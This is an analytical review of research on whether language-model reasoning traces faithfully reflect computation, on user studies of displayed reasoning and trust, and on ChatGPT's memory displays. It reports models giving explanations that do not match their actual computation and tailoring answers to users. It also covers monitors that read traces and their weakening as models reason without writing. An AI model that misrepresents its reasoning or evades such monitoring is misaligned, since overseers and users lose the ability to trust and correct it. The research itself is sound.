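Some researchers reject the idea that a trace is a record of thinking. One position paper is titled *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, and *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) argues that the reasoning happens in the model's internal activity instead. Sceptics can argue that because training mainly rewards correct answers, it will favour a trace that leads to more of them, whether or not the trace means anything to a reader. In an earlier study, *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, models trained to generate rows of dots before answering solved some problems that they couldn't solve without them. The dots allowed the models to do more computation, but a reader could learn nothing from them.

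Barez and colleagues also argue that a language model processes many things in parallel, while a trace is a single sequence of text. Asked for 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku combined a rough estimate of the total with other calculations, but when asked how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. In another case, a model's trace gave the long side of a triangle as 16, then used the correct value, 13, in a later step without mentioning the change. Deleting the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a trace about the square root of 144 did not stop the model from answering 12.

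The most direct way to test this view is to edit or delete steps in the reasoning. If the answer stays the same, the changed text did not help produce it. Researchers can also look for the answer in the model's internal activity partway through the trace. If the answer is already settled by then, the rest of the trace may be what *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) calls "epiphenomenal", meaning that it accompanies the answer without helping to produce it.

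The name matters because people, including researchers, rely on it. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers about reasoning traces and found that 21.7% of them depended on the trace being a true account of the model's computation. Of the 35 papers on medical AI, 14 did.

### The case for reading them

Most of the sceptics' examples are easy questions such as 12 × 12, whose answer a model has probably memorized. *Reasoning for No Reason* raises the same problem with the hint experiment, since a model can repeat a hint without reasoning about it.

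Harder problems may force a model to use the reasoning it writes. A standard model does a fixed amount of computation for each token. If a problem needs more steps in sequence than that allows, the model has to write down an intermediate result and use it when generating later tokens. An error in that result will usually carry through to the answer. Barez and colleagues accept that traces may be more faithful on difficult tasks for this reason.

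*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) is a position paper whose authors include researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). It accepts that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed but argues that traces are still useful in practice because they can reveal an intention to misbehave. A trace can do this even if it omits a great deal.

The test of this claim is whether reading the trace lets someone predict something about the model's behaviour that they couldn't predict otherwise. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, OpenAI researchers found that monitors that read traces outperformed those that saw only the model's actions, and that longer traces were typically more informative. Gema and colleagues found much less benefit when they asked a monitor to detect tailored answers. Their stronger monitor scored between 0.71 and 0.73, where 0.5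 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Reading the trace added at most about 0.02 to the score when the cue was in the user's message, and nothing detectable when the cue came from a tool.

These results are compatible, because a model can slant an opinion to suit a user without first writing anything down. The evidence supports reading traces to follow the steps of a long calculation or a complicated task, but gives little support for using them to learn whether something else in the context influenced a recommendation.

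### When hard problems no longer need writing

The case for using reasoning text to see how a model reached its answer depends on which problems the model can't solve without writing, and that set is shrinking. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports from AISI's tests that many properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". Ifeng, a Chinese news site, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models were limited to problems that would take the student about 6 minutes.

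OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models reason better without writing out their reasoning when the base model, before any further training, predicts text better. Some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites reports that Astra is a looped transformer, a design that runs the same layers several times, so it can compute more before it writes anything. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they improve.

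A model's ability to solve a problem without writing weakens the argument that its computation must have depended on the text, though the model may still use what it writes.

### What a full trace would add to a "thinking" panel

A panel with the full trace would accurately show the text the model generated, but the label "thinking" also implies that the answer came from this text. That is a reasonable approximation when the model needed the written steps but doubtful when it didn't, and the panel looks the same in both cases. A label such as "Text written before the answer" would avoid this implication.

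Users could still draw some conclusions from such a panel. If the trace behind a hotel recommendation mentions a stored note about the user's budget, the note probably influenced the recommendation. A note that the trace doesn't mention could also have influenced it.

Readers also can't reliably tell which traces are faithful. For *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two experts labelled more than 1,000 traces from four models, looking for signs such as skipped steps and explanations built to fit an answer already chosen. They judged the trace unfaithful for 185 of the 790 correct answers, so a correct answer doesn't guarantee a faithful trace. Even the experts' labels are estimates, because a model can take a shortcut and still write a trace with no visible flaw.

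Short reasoning traces may become more misleading than long ones. A user who sees two lines of "thinking", or none, may assume the question was easy, even if the model did a lot of work that it didn't write down.

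## Whether displayed reasoning helps people catch wrong answers

A reader who can't tell whether a reasoning trace is faithful might still use it to catch a mistake. If the trace multiplies 7 by 8 and gets 54, the answer is suspect whatever the model computed internally. To find out whether people catch such mistakes, researchers need to show them a mix of right and wrong answers.

### Eight hard problems, half answered wrongly

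In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge whether DeepSeek-R1's answers to exam problems were correct. (Kambhampati is the computer scientist who told VentureBeat that most users can't make sense of raw traces.) The problems covered mathematics, physics and chemistry and came from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. Most participants could not solve them, and they usually knew enough to follow an explanation but not enough to check the answer. Each participant saw eight problems, four with right answers and four with wrong ones, and earned a fixed $3 plus 25 cents for every correct judgement.

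The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five displays:

- **Answer alone**
- **Full trace:** the answer with R1's reasoning trace
- **Summary:** the answer with a summary of the trace by GPT-4o-mini, in under 250 words
- **One-sided explanation:** the answer with an argument that it was correct, which another model, DeepSeek V3, wrote afterwards
- **Two-sided explanation:** the answer with arguments from DeepSeek V3 both for and against it

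The main measure is false trust, the percentage of answers a person judged correct that were wrong. Someone who judges ten answers correct when four are wrong has a false trust of 40%.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.1% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.5% |
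| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 57.5% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.0% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

People did poorly with every display. The best groups judged correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. In four of the five groups, people accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

### Did the traces persuade people regardless of correctness?

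Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", because they make people accept more answers whether or not the answers are correct. They also write in their introduction that both significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone. Their results contradict this, since false trust was higher with the answer alone than in any of the other four groups.

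Traces raised acceptance of right answers from 60.4% to 75.0%, but acceptance of wrong answers stayed at 54%. The claim about persuasion therefore also fails for traces, because if they persuaded people regardless of correctness, acceptance of wrong answers would have risen too.

Another table in the paper, which reports accuracy and recall, offers a check on this. Recall is the share of right answers that people accepted. Because half the answers were wrong, accuracy is the average of recall and the share of wrong answers rejected. Rearranged, in percent, this gives:

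wrong answers accepted = 100 + recall − 2 × accuracy

With a trace, recall was 76.0 and accuracy 60.4, so people accepted 100 + 76.0 − 120.8 = 55.2% of the wrong answers. The same calculation gives 53.3% for the answer alone, 52.2% for a summary, 58.4% for a one-sided explanation and 46.9% for a two-sided one. Some of these differ slightly from the direct figures because the paper's tables don't agree exactly, but in both sets of figures, a trace changed the acceptance of wrong answers by no more than about two points compared with the answer alone.

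The sample is too small to show that traces have no effect on wrong answers. Each group of 25 made about 100 judgements of wrong answers. A rough calculation that treats these as independent puts the true effect of a trace anywhere from a 14-point decrease to a 14-point increase in the share of wrong answers accepted. For right answers, the same method gives an increase of 2 to 28 points. The uncertainty is probably greater than these ranges suggest, because each person made several judgements. The experiment therefore offers some evidence that traces make people more likely to accept right answers, but doesn't establish whether they make people more or less likely to accept wrong ones.

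The paper's 15 significance tests don't settle this, because they all compare other conditions with the two-sided explanation, and none compares the trace with the answer alone. People who saw a two-sided explanation made more correct judgements than people who saw the answer alone (p = 0.032), and accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw a one-sided explanation (p = 0.017). Neither result would remain significant after a strict correction for 15 tests.

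False trust fell when people saw reasoning traces, even though they accepted wrong answers as often as before. This measure is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, so it falls when people accept more right answers, even if they catch no more of the wrong ones.

False trust also depends on how often the AI is right. If an AI were right 90% of the time and people accepted right and wrong answers at the rates Palod and colleagues found with traces, false trust would be about 7% instead of 42%, but people would still accept 54 of every 100 wrong answers. The researchers chose an error rate of one half to give people plenty of errors to catch, so their percentages don't estimate false trust in everyday use.

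After each judgement, participants who had seen any reasoning said whether it had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They had accepted 86.7% of the answers when they called the reasoning helpful and 35.6% when they called it unhelpful. The reported percentages imply that participants found the reasoning helpful for 43 of the 54 wrong answers they accepted after seeing it. Some people may have called the reasoning helpful because they had already accepted the answer. Even so, finding it helpful was a poor sign of a correct judgement, since 55.8% of judgements were correct when participants called the reasoning helpful and 66.7% when they called it unhelpful.

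### Arguments for and against an answer

People accepted wrong answers least often when shown the two-sided explanation, which Palod and colleagues recommend as a first step towards better explanations. Compared with the answer alone, both the two-sided explanation and the summary helped people accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones, although the summary helped less. Palod and colleagues credit only the two-sided explanation with doing both.

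False trust fell from 47.3% with the answer alone to 40.9% with the two-sided explanation, a difference of only seven judgements. These percentages fit groups of 24 people, one short of the planned 25, with 192 judgements per group. Each group accepted 110 answers, of which 52 were wrong with the answer alone and 45 with the two-sided explanation. In the paper's own test, the difference in wrong answers accepted is not significant (p = 0.156).

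The method plausibly works, because a one-sided explanation gives the reader no reason to reject an answer. But the model has to argue against every answer, including the right ones. In one example, R1 had correctly worked out an integral as π²/4 − 2. The arguments against it listed mistakes that someone might make, such as mishandling a substitution or getting −1 for a step that should give 1, although R1's solution contained no mistakes. A reader who took these arguments seriously might reject a right answer, and people did accept fewer right answers with two-sided explanations than with traces (67.7% compared with 75.0%).

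The two-sided explanation also doesn't record how R1 reached its answer, because DeepSeek V3 wrote it from the question and the answer, without R1's trace. Participants still said that it helped them understand how the model reached its answer in 72.4% of cases. The figure was 83.0% for one-sided explanations, which DeepSeek V3 wrote in the same way, and 56.5% for R1's actual trace.

### Solving problems with an AI's help

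Chatbot users often work on a problem themselves instead of grading a finished answer. *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 559 US adults and ten logic questions like those in the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools. For each question, participants had to message a chatbot at least once and then choose their own answer. The researchers, one of whom works at Microsoft, selected questions so that the AI was right on exactly five of the ten.

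One group of 187 people saw only GPT-5's answer, and another of 189 also saw a summary of its reasoning. The remaining 183 saw a full reasoning trace. Since GPT-5's full traces aren't public, this group used a different model, gpt-oss-20b, and had to press a button after the trace to see the answer.

| Average result | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly (of 10) | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
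| Participants' own estimate (of 10) | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| Interest and enjoyment (−3 to 3) | 0.73 | 1.31 | 1.32 |

Someone who copied all the AI's answers would score 5. People who saw only the answer therefore gained a net of slightly more than one question by answering differently from the AI, and people who saw the full trace gained less than half a question.

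The fairest comparison is between the answer alone and the summary, because both came from GPT-5. Summaries raised trust by about a fifth of a point and made the chat more enjoyable, but did not detectably change how many questions people got right. Similarly, in the experiment by Cox and colleagues, invented "thoughts" made a chatbot seem warmer even though its advice came from the same prompt.

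The lower score with a full trace is harder to interpret, because the model, the amount of text and the hidden answer all changed together. Fernandes and colleagues matched the two models on how many questions they got right, but one model's wrong answers may still have been more convincing. They acknowledge these problems but argue that hiding the answer should have encouraged people to think for themselves, so the true harm from traces may be larger than measured. That follows only if people used the pause to think, and some may instead have misread a long trace and never pressed the button.

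All three groups overestimated their own scores, by 1.74 questions with the answer alone, 1.96 with a summary and 2.44 with a full trace. The estimates themselves hardly differed between groups, so the gap was widest with full traces because those participants did worse and didn't notice. Fernandes and colleagues instead take the results as a sign that traces inflate people's view of their own performance.

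In the researchers' statistical model, people who enjoyed the chat more also overestimated themselves more, and trust added little once enjoyment was taken into account. The researchers suggest that participants treated a smooth, pleasant exchange as evidence of their own success. Their explanation rests on a correlation between questionnaires filled in at the end of the study, and summaries did not significantly increase overestimation. Participants who reported monitoring their own thinking more carefully also overestimated themselves slightly more, so warning people about overconfidence may not be enough.

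In the full-trace group, 35.3% of participants described relying on the AI as their main source of answers, compared with 27.5% of the summary group. Another 20.8% of the full-trace group and 28.6% of the summary group described working out an answer first and then comparing it with the AI's. About one in ten people with full traces found them a burden, and one asked the chatbot to "dumb it down".

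Fernandes and colleagues recommend asking users for their own tentative solution before showing the AI's, but they did not test this. The closest they came was a button that held back the answer in the full-trace group. That group scored lowest, although its members could wait without thinking.

### Noticing a flaw in the reasoning

To catch a wrong answer by reading the reasoning, a person has to notice the flaw and reject the answer because of it. In several studies, researchers have planted flaws in the reasoning to test whether people notice them.

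In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one example of a model's reasoning about a moral situation, with a picture and a verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound. They had altered the rest by removing an important step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. They asked participants directly whether the reasoning contained an error.

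About two-thirds of people reported an error when the reasoning contained a contradiction (69.0%) or an invented detail (66.3%). Only 39.4% did so when a step was missing, and some of them were probably guessing, since 15.5% reported an error even in sound reasoning. A missing step also barely changed how much people agreed with the verdict. Agreement averaged 4.00 on a 7-point scale, compared with 4.21 for sound reasoning.

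Participants were worst at spotting missing steps, and the reasoning summaries in commercial products can leave out the step that went wrong. Ordinary users may do worse than these participants, since nobody asks them to look for errors.

Confident wording in the reasoning, such as "definitely" or "without doubt", lowered the odds that a reader reported an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording. It had no detectable effect on whether readers agreed with the verdict or on how much they said they trusted the reasoning.

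*Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it matters when the reasoning appears. In the study, 68 people were given factual questions with answers and a step-by-step rationale. One group saw the rationale at once, another saw it after a short delay, and a third had to click a button to reveal it. The groups accepted 89%, 95% and 88% of the answers respectively. Neither acceptance nor trust differed significantly between the groups, but with fewer than 25 people in each, the study could have missed a small or moderate effect.

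Every participant saw both sound and flawed rationales, some of which ended with a sentence about how certain the model was. People accepted 94% of answers with a sound rationale and 86% with a flawed one. The closing sentence made a larger difference. People accepted 96% of answers when it expressed confidence (e.g. "I am confident in my reasoning") and 84% when it expressed doubt.

But a flawed rationale doesn't always mean a wrong answer. In Sun and colleagues' example, the model is asked whether Miami is on the American West Coast and correctly answers no. The flawed rationale first puts Miami in California, then concludes that it is not on the West Coast. A reader who rejected the answer because of that mistake would be wrong. The study therefore shows that people react to flaws, but not that this leads to better decisions. It also had no group without a rationale, so it can't show whether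 having one helps.

### Which format makes errors easiest to find?

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared six ways of laying out reasoning. They recruited 50 people through university classes and used arithmetic, factual and logic problems that GPT-5 had answered correctly in all six formats. They planted a single error, a wrong calculation or a false premise, in some of the texts. Participants had to say whether a text contained an error and, if so, in which step.

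| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms on sound reasoning | Planted errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Majority choice from several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan followed by solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller questions | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template applied to the problem | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

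The plain steps did best on both tests, while the most popular format, a plan followed by a solution, did much worse. Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer formats that don't help them check. Their evidence on preference is weak, because the 26% and 22% shares represent only 13 and 11 of 50 people. Asked which format made errors easiest to detect, participants most often chose the plain steps, with 16 votes, so they were partly aware of what helped them.

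The difference in finding errors is more convincing than the difference in false alarms. The percentages are consistent with participants locating 21 of 22 errors with plain steps and 12 of 21 with a plan. The false alarm rates of 7.7% and 19.2% are consistent with two and five cases out of 26, so that difference could be chance. Participants also saw the same problem in all six formats, so they may have found errors by comparing versions, whereas a chatbot user normally sees only one.

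### Why readers prefer tidy explanations to raw traces

The plain steps in that study were already tidy, averaging about four per problem. A raw trace is much longer and less orderly. In R1's trace for the integral, the model derives a rule about symmetry, writes "But wait", and derives the rule again. After reaching the answer, it checks the conditions once more, then considers how to format the letter A.

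GPT-4o-mini's summary of that trace is a few sentences long. It replaces most of the integration with "After performing the necessary calculations, we find" and then gives the result. The summary is pleasant to read, but readers couldn't see a mistake in those calculations.

In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) divided 100 people into four groups, each of which rated one kind of reasoning on the same five questions. On a 5-point scale, people rated their understanding of the reasoning at 3.46 for R1's raw traces and 4.55 for summaries of those traces. Mental demand was 4.65 for raw traces and 2.87 for summaries, and frustration was 4.58 and 2.04. Explanations written after the fact scored close to the summaries.

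Readers also agreed more strongly that the summaries had "no major gaps or missing reasoning steps" (4.54, compared with 3.33 for the raw traces). But GPT-4o-mini wrote each summary from one of those traces, with instructions to use fewer than 100 words, so the summaries would normally have contained fewer of the steps. People seem to have judged completeness by how smoothly the text read.

Psychologists have found that people often mistake the ease of taking in information, known as "processing fluency", for understanding. Fernandes and colleagues use this idea to explain their results, and it fits the ratings that Bhambri and colleagues collected, but none of these studies tested it by making the same content easier or harder to read. People also prefer tidy text because raw traces take effort to read. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) reports that one small reasoning model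 generates an average of more than 15,000 tokens on mathematics questions, and readers faced with that much text tend to skim.

Felder and colleagues built a tool that makes a reasoning trace easier to read. A language model divides the trace into labelled phases and summarizes each one. The reader can open any phase to see the original text, for example to check "the necessary calculations". In a study with 18 people, participants described the model's reasoning more accurately with the tool than with raw text, and found it easier. The study did not test whether they could tell if the answer was wrong.

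### Where the studies disagree

The two experiments with full traces had opposite results. In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw a trace judged correctly about 7 percentage points more often than people who saw only the answer, though this difference could be due to chance. In the study by Fernandes and colleagues, people who saw a trace answered 0.7 fewer questions out of ten correctly, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

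Expertise could explain this. Most of the high-school graduates couldn't solve the science problems, so the trace gave them a basis for judging the answers. The logic questions need only careful reading, and people may have relied on a long trace when they could have reasoned better themselves. Palod and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When people said they couldn't solve a problem, they judged 58.9% of answers correctly with a trace and 46.7% without. When they said they knew the answer immediately, they judged 63.6% correctly with a trace and 80.0% without. But few people claimed to know the answer, so this pattern needs testing in a larger experiment.

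The difference in tasks could also be responsible. People judging a finished answer have their attention directed to possible mistakes, while people who have to produce an answer may be glad to adopt the AI's. The studies also used different models. Palod and colleagues showed every group answers from R1, whereas Fernandes and colleagues compared traces from gpt-oss-20b with answers from GPT-5. An experiment could separate these explanations by showing the same model's answers with and without the trace, both to people who can solve the problems and to people who can't.

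The studies of tone also have conflicting results. Confident language made people accept more answers in Sun and colleagues' study but did not change agreement in Park and colleagues' study. Sun and colleagues' participants saw certain and uncertain versions one after another, which made the contrast obvious, while each of Park and colleagues' participants saw only one version. People may also be less willing to defer to a confident machine on moral questions than on geography.

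Error-finding rates range from 39% for missing steps in moral reasoning to 95.5% for errors in a short list of steps. This difference probably comes from the material, since readers can check a wrong calculation on the page but can notice a missing step only if they know what should have been there.

Results were most consistent for summaries of the reasoning. Summaries did not clearly improve people's performance in either of the two experiments that compared them with showing the answer alone, and they increased trust in the larger one. This comparison matters most for users of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, who see summaries rather than reasoning traces.

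All of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and the two that measured people's performance had the AI give wrong answers half the time. Current models make fewer mistakes, and those that remain may be harder to see. Participants who often see wrong answers also have more reason to stay alert than someone whose chatbot has been right for weeks. None of these experiments tested whether displayed reasoning helps people catch errors they no longer expect.

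## Memory notices and memory summaries in ChatGPT

Unlike a reasoning panel, which is about a single answer, a memory display is about what the product has kept from earlier chats and may add to the context of later ones. People may therefore rely on it when deciding what to confide. OpenAI has rebuilt ChatGPT's memory twice since 2024, and only the first version came with a full list of what it stored.

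### Saved memories, 2024

OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT in February 2024. According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), users could ask ChatGPT to remember something or "let it pick up details itself". In one example, a parent mentions a toddler who loves jellyfish, and ChatGPT later suggests a jellyfish in a party hat for the toddler's birthday card.

Willison (2024) found the memory mechanism in the instructions the model received at the start of each conversation. These instructions described a tool called "bio". When the model sent a message to this tool, ChatGPT stored the text as a note and added it to the context of later chats.

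Users could read the notes in the settings and delete them one by one. In September 2024, OpenAI added a "Memory updated" notice, linked to the full list, that appeared in the chat when ChatGPT saved a note. No notice appeared when ChatGPT later used the note. One person Zhang and colleagues interviewed complained that ChatGPT "won't tell you which memory was used".

In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) report that in their own tests, ChatGPT sometimes saved a memory without showing a notice, so the absence of a notice did not reliably mean that nothing had been saved.

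### A hidden profile, 2025

On April 10, 2025, OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory to all of a paying user's past chats. Free users got a lighter version in June. ChatGPT kept the saved notes and also began using what OpenAI called "insights" from the user's chat history.

In *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, Willison (2025) draws on an investigation by Johann Rehberger to report that ChatGPT kept a detailed summary of the user's earlier conversations, updated it frequently and added it to the context of every new chat. Willison got the model to print what appeared to be his own summary. It had long paragraphs on his technical interests and described him as "an avid birdwatcher with a particular fondness for pelicans". It also included statistics he had never seen, such as a count of his last 121 messages in which 30 were rated "good interaction quality" and 9 were rated bad.

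The settings had a switch for this feature but no page that displayed the profile, and Willison first noticed the profile's influence by accident. He uploaded a photo of his dog and asked ChatGPT to dress it in a pelican costume. ChatGPT added the costume and a large blue sign reading "Half Moon Bay", the Californian town where he lives. When he asked about the sign, ChatGPT replied that it suited the setting of the photo and that he had mentioned being in Half Moon Bay before. This explanation is probably right, because the profile placed him in that town.

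The influence of memory was harder to spot than an unwanted sign when Willison tested whether ChatGPT could work out where a photo was taken. He realized that it could tell his location from earlier chats, so he had to restart the experiment. Someone who didn't know about the profile would have thought the model had worked out the location from the landscape.

Users also couldn't tell whether a mistake came from memory or was newly made up. In Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you*, a reporter asked for a portrait based on what ChatGPT remembered. The portrait included a wedding ring, though the reporter was no longer married. The ring may have come from an outdated detail in memory, or the model may have made it up.

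### Background synthesis, 2026

In June 2026, OpenAI launched a new memory system built on a method it calls "dreaming". A background process combines many conversations into up-to-date information about the user. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the 2025 profile as the first version of this method, which only supplemented the saved notes until the June 2026 launch.

OpenAI's main complaint about saved notes was that they became outdated. A note that someone is travelling to Singapore in July is wrong by August. The new process updates it to record that the trip has happened, so that a request for takeaway doesn't bring up restaurants in Singapore. It also picks up details that users mention without asking ChatGPT to remember them.

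Besides past chats, ChatGPT can use saved memories, custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* (October 2026 version). It looks for relevant context when this is likely to improve the answer, rather than searching the user's history for every reply. Memory can also change a web search, for instance by adding a dietary preference to a restaurant query.

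ChatGPT users can view and correct a memory summary in the settings. A second display, "Sources", may appear below a reply and list the chats, notes, files or emails that helped to personalize it. OpenAI introduced Sources in May 2026, together with a new default model, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT's new default model is more factual and better at personalization*.

The Sources feature partly addresses the complaint from Zhang and colleagues' interviews by marking when the product uses a memory. But a background process can store something after the user has closed the chat, when a notice in the conversation would come too late. The October help page does not mention the "Memory updated" notice. Some users can still switch back to the older list of saved memories.

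### What the help page adds to the display

OpenAI's help page discloses several limits that the displays and their labels do not make obvious.

| Display or control | What a user might assume | What OpenAI's help page explains |
|---|---|---|
| Memory summary | It lists everything ChatGPT has stored about me | It is a high-level view and may omit details |
| Sources | Nothing else personalized this reply | It may not show every factor |
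| "Don't mention this again" | ChatGPT has deleted the information | ChatGPT will refer to it less, but the original chat, file or email remains |
| "Delete and turn off memory" | My history is gone | Past chats remain, and ChatGPT may draw on them again if I turn memory back on |
| Memory switched off | ChatGPT uses nothing from earlier chats | Limited safety and security uses continue in rare, high-risk situations |
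| Temporary chat | It starts with no information about me | It can use existing memories unless I choose "Unpersonalized" at the start |

None of these labels is false. "Don't mention this again" is even precise, since it refers only to mentioning the information, not deleting it. But when ChatGPT stops mentioning something, a user could easily conclude that the information is gone, because mentions are the most obvious sign that ChatGPT still has it.

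The last row also shows that a user who learned the rule correctly can later be wrong if they never reread the help page. When memory launched in 2024, OpenAI told users that temporary chats "won't use memory". By October 2026, temporary chats still didn't create memories, but they could use existing ones.

The summary may leave out details that are less relevant, that come from sources ChatGPT does not display individually, or that are "unsuitable for the summary". The third reason is the most troublesome for anyone using the summary to check what ChatGPT has stored. If a user's illness is missing, the user can't tell whether ChatGPT never stored it or stored it and left it out of the summary.

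### A deleted chat about an illness

Suppose a user tells ChatGPT that she has coeliac disease and asks for a week of dinner recipes. No "Memory updated" notice appears. The next day she deletes the chat and assumes that ChatGPT no longer has the information. According to OpenAI's help page, any of the following may remain:

- **A saved memory.** ChatGPT stores these separately from chats, so deleting the chat does not automatically delete the memory.
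- **Information in the synthesized memory.** The background process may already have used the chat, and a deletion can take time to reach everything derived from it. The summary page may not show the detail in the meantime.
- **Other chats.** She may have mentioned the disease when asking about a restaurant, perhaps in a chat she has since archived.
- **Files and emails.** A test result may be in her ChatGPT file library, or a letter from a clinic in a connected Gmail account.
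- **Logs.** If she finds a saved memory and deletes it, OpenAI may keep a log of it for up to 30 days for safety and debugging.

OpenAI may also have used the chat to improve its models if she had left that setting on.

It is also possible that nothing remains, but her screen would look the same either way. To be reasonably sure, she would have to check the summary, the saved memories, her other chats, her files and her connected apps. Sources may show where the information came from, but only after ChatGPT has used it, for example by suggesting only gluten-free restaurants.

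She could have avoided most of this by starting an unpersonalized temporary chat, but she would have had to know before typing that she would want the information forgotten. In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) collected 179 incidents from 146 people who had told a chatbot something and later wanted it to forget. They sorted the incidents into 15 categories, including some that the usual legal lists of sensitive data leave out, such as moments of emotional vulnerability. They recruited only people who had felt such a wish, so the study can't show how common it is, but it does show that some people recognize what they want to keep private only after they have shared it.

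### The study of 2,050 saved memories

Most evidence about what ChatGPT stores comes from its oldest memory system, because the saved notes appeared in the files users could download. For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) recruited 80 ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. The participants requested copies of their data under the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, and donated them to the researchers.

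The files recorded each message the model sent to the "bio" tool. Dash and colleagues found 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the 80 users.

#### Who decided what to save

The researchers searched the message that preceded each entry for words such as "remember", "store" and "save". They found a request in 84 cases (4%), and ChatGPT had created the other 96% of entries without one.

A keyword search can miss an unusually worded request, but two larger analyses had similar results. Zaman and Hoque allowed for misspellings and searched in several languages, and still traced only 4.64% of 7,051 memory logs from 766 users to a request. Garimella, in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, puts the share at 0.6% of 12,112 memories. Garimella's data also came from 766 users, apparently the same ones, so the two figures are not independent.

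OpenAI had said from the start that ChatGPT could pick up details on its own. But in 2026 it wrote that saved memories in the old system had depended on "strong cues", and its only example was an instruction to remember something. That example is unrepresentative, since nearly all the saved memories in the donated files were created without such an instruction.

#### Personal and psychological information

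Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o to label the entries. It labelled 28% of them as containing personal data, as the GDPR defines it. Only 7% fell into the law's special categories, which include health and religion, but 54% of participants had at least one such item in memory, and 35% had something about their health. When two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, GPT-4o's labels matched theirs 74% of the time on average, so the percentages are approximate.

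The study also reports psychological insights in 52% of entries. Most of these were probably less intimate than the term suggests, because it covered desires, intentions, emotions, perceptions, knowledge and beliefs. Desires, which included ordinary preferences and goals, appeared in 73% of the psychological entries, or about 38% of all entries, while emotions appeared in only about 7% of all entries. One entry recorded a user's fear of failure in career decisions, and another recorded that a user hadn't known what a Gantt chart was.

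Garimella likewise found that about 65% of memories held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a way of working. The rest included lists of psychiatric drugs with doses, a database password, and identifying details about other people, such as users' children and former partners. More than one user in four had memories with such details about others.

#### How accurate the entries were

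Dash and colleagues describe 84% of the memories as "directly grounded in user context". This figure is the average share of an entry's words that appeared somewhere in the user's history, not the share of entries that were true. A long history contains most common words, and the researchers also counted earlier memories as part of it, so an old mistake could raise the score of a new one. When they compared each entry only with the message that triggered it, the overlap was 47%.

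In another test, which came closer to measuring accuracy, they asked GPT-4o whether each entry followed from the user's history. It judged that 77% of entries repeated or paraphrased something in the history, 14% were logical inferences, 5% had weak support and 4% had none. In one weakly supported case, a user asked for "bands like Nirvana" and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana." Some scores were unfairly low because the user had uploaded a file that GPT-4o couldn't see.

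#### What still applies

All of these figures describe saved notes, not the 2025 profile or the current system. The 96% figure is still informative about the older list, which some users can switch back to. Background synthesis is designed to store information without a request, so measuring how often it does so would add little.

The figures for personal and psychological information reflect what people told ChatGPT and what an earlier version saved, so the current proportions could be quite different. Dash and colleagues offer a hint of how they might differ. They trained and prompted smaller models to imitate ChatGPT's note-taking, then applied them both to messages that had led to a saved memory and to messages that had not. In this simulation, the additional entries were not mostly trivia. The share of entries with sensitive information rose from 28% to between 32% and 35%, and the share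 with psychological information rose from 52% to between 55% and 59%.

The accuracy figures apply least well to memory summaries. A summary that merges years of chats and is revised over time has more chances to go wrong than a note based on one message, though it may also correct old errors, as in OpenAI's example of the trip to Singapore. OpenAI reports better recall and fewer outdated answers in its tests, but these measure how useful the replies are, not whether every stored detail is true. Outsiders will find that harder to check than before because, according to Zaman and Hoque, the files that users could download in September 2026 no longer seemed to include memory entries.

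### The September 2026 audit of health information

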